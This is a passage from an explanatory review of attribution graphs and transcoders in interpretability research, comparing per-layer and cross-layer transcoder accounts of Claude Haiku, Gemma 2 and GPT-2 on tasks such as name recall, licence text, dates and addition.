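Sometimes an answer depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress. If something suppresses them by mistake, the model may invent an answer. Their inactivity then explains the invented answer, but a standard attribution graph omits them because it includes only active features.

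Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 because the prompt is a question and −3 from a feature for a famous name. Its pre-activation is −1, so the feature is off and the graph omits it, along with the −3 edge that explains why the model answered. With an unfamiliar name, the −3 disappears and the feature turns on.

Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise. They focused on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher can then take the features that were active only for Batkin, add them to the graph for Michael Jordan, and see what suppresses them.

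This remedy requires some idea of what to compare, whereas attribution graphs are attractive partly because researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. Edge patching always needs a second prompt, which is an advantage here if the prompt is well chosen. To search more widely, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would turn on after a single ablation. Any prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive, so checking each one isn't practical.

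### Copenhagen and Denmark

Graphs of the same prompt can also differ depending on the transcoder. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph collapses.

In the PLT graph, a set of Copenhagen features also activates a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. None of this appears in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model works this way too, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

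The two graphs imply different results from suppressing the first Denmark feature. If the reinforcement is real, Copenhagen features in later layers should weaken. If the CLT graph is right, those later features are the continued output of features in layer 1 and should change little.

### Memorisation or general rules in a software licence

The disagreement is larger for a passage of the MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 predicts " sell" with a probability close to 1. The researchers who built the Boolean network compared a PLT graph and a CLT graph of this prediction and reached a different explanation from each.

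In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce " sell". One promotes all forms of the word, including " sold" and " selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as " edit", " build" and " install". The first group receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and the second from the verbs already in the list. A few direct connections from words specific to the licence may reflect memorisation. On this account, the prediction comes mostly from general language rules, and memorised information corrects it.

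The CLT graph also includes features that promote forms of "sell" and one that is active at every comma in this particular list. But these connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which respond either to individual tokens or to almost any text. This suggests that the model recites a memorised passage and makes little use of general rules. The researchers couldn't find any CLT counterpart to the PLT's features for lists of verbs.

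They checked whether those PLT features work outside the licence. A language model generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. The features are therefore specific to such lists, although they miss nearly half of them.

The researchers also steered the features with a factor of −0.7, and Gemma predicted " selling" instead of " sell". The same features were active on an invented licence with a similar list, and steering them shifted the predictions towards forms such as " publishing" and " printing".

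These tests show that the features can influence verb form in more than one text. They are weaker evidence about where the features get their input, which is what the two graphs disagree about. The features directly promote present-tense verbs, so reversing them would favour other verb forms whether general rules or memorised text had activated them. A more decisive test would cut only the connections from the earlier verb features.

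The CLT's account is consistent with its training penalty, which tends to favour shortcuts. But the researchers acknowledge that the PLT may be wrong instead. Gemma may use a shallow lookup table for the licence, in which case the CLT is correct and the PLT adds intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't use.

### Activity by layer

The same researchers looked for signs of skipped steps beyond this one passage. They trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active ones. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number in every layer. The researchers trained the PLTs jointly, like the CLT, so the difference is unlikely to come from the activations alone.

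For Gemma 2, the researchers used existing transcoders to build graphs for several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, handwritten prompts and sentences from the internet. They then added up the positive edges into the most likely token's logit, layer by layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

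Both results would be expected if CLTs skip intermediate steps, but also if CLTs only merge duplicates, as intended. Suppose 12 features persist unchanged through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The PLTs would have 12 active features in each layer, while a CLT could have 12 in the first layer and none afterwards, without omitting any computation. The profiles therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from skipped steps. For Gemma, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different research groups, so differences in training may have contributed.

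### Partial agreement with earlier findings

Some graphs match what one would expect from a model's answer. When Gemma 2 completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues note that the graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Direct logit attribution would credit the "Austin" features without showing that Texas came in between.

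Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* makes a stricter comparison, using a task that researchers had already studied by other means. In this task, GPT-2 small must complete the dates of a war with a later year. Hanna et al. found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the start date and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

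The researchers selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. They then ran the model with about 100 start years and used direct logit attribution to measure which years each feature promoted. The table describes five of the features they found most interesting.

| Feature | Start years with an effect | End years promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Mainly above 60 |
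| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The first feature was the strongest input to "18". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly just before later dates, including one in Roman numerals, which fits the earlier explanation. But its direct effect hardly depended on the start year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 90. The neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the start year much more consistently.

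Other features seemed too narrow or even unsuited to the task. One worked only when the war began in 1711, and another promoted small numbers. The feature that favoured even years after odd ones also responded to the middle of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. It ranked 6th of 146 features for the answer "20".

Goodfire suggests two reasons for the mismatch. Direct logit attribution scores each feature alone, ignoring interactions, and the researchers selected all the features from one prompt. Averaging over many prompts might remove irrelevant features and reveal a circuit closer to the earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues add that sparse transcoders probably favour narrow features. The comparison relied on scores and examples, not ablations, so it doesn't show which features GPT-2 needs.

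The results for addition in Haiku are similar. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When they reversed the features for the 6, the answer changed to 98, which keeps the original tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. This supports the idea that the paths are separate. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

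Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show something like a lookup table instead, with separate features for combinations such as "6 + 9". Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because transcoder training doesn't reward preserving it. A graph may therefore correctly trace how Haiku adds two particular numbers and still miss a rule that applies to all numbers.

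### Graphs that cover only part of a model

Another source of error is that some graphs use transcoders for only some layers. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, used them for the first six of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-chat. Their version of the model chose the original's most likely token 99.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the graph because most layers were unchanged and error corrections filled the gaps in the rest. Ablating the top three features changed none of the four outcomes they tested. They infer that the behaviour depends on many features, but the important ones may also be in the 26 layers they didn't cover.

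Good results on a few layers may also be weak evidence about the others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that an image model works almost as well as before when transcoders replace only its late MLPs, but its performance drops when they replace the MLPs in every layer and at every token position. CLTs and PLTs behaved similarly in this test.

Attributions that cover every layer still need to be tested on the original model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in the language part of Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text. They describe the circuits they found as real causal mechanisms. However, they ran all their interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced, so they didn't test whether the circuits are causal in the original.

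Findings can also weaken when repeated on another model. *DifFRACT* repeated its experiment on unwanted red objects with two more image generators. Results were similar on FLUX.1[dev], a close relative of the first model. On SD3.5-medium, features chosen with the graph still corrected the colour more often and destroyed fewer objects than features chosen by co-activation, but they destroyed about a third of the objects, compared with 13.8% in the original experiment.
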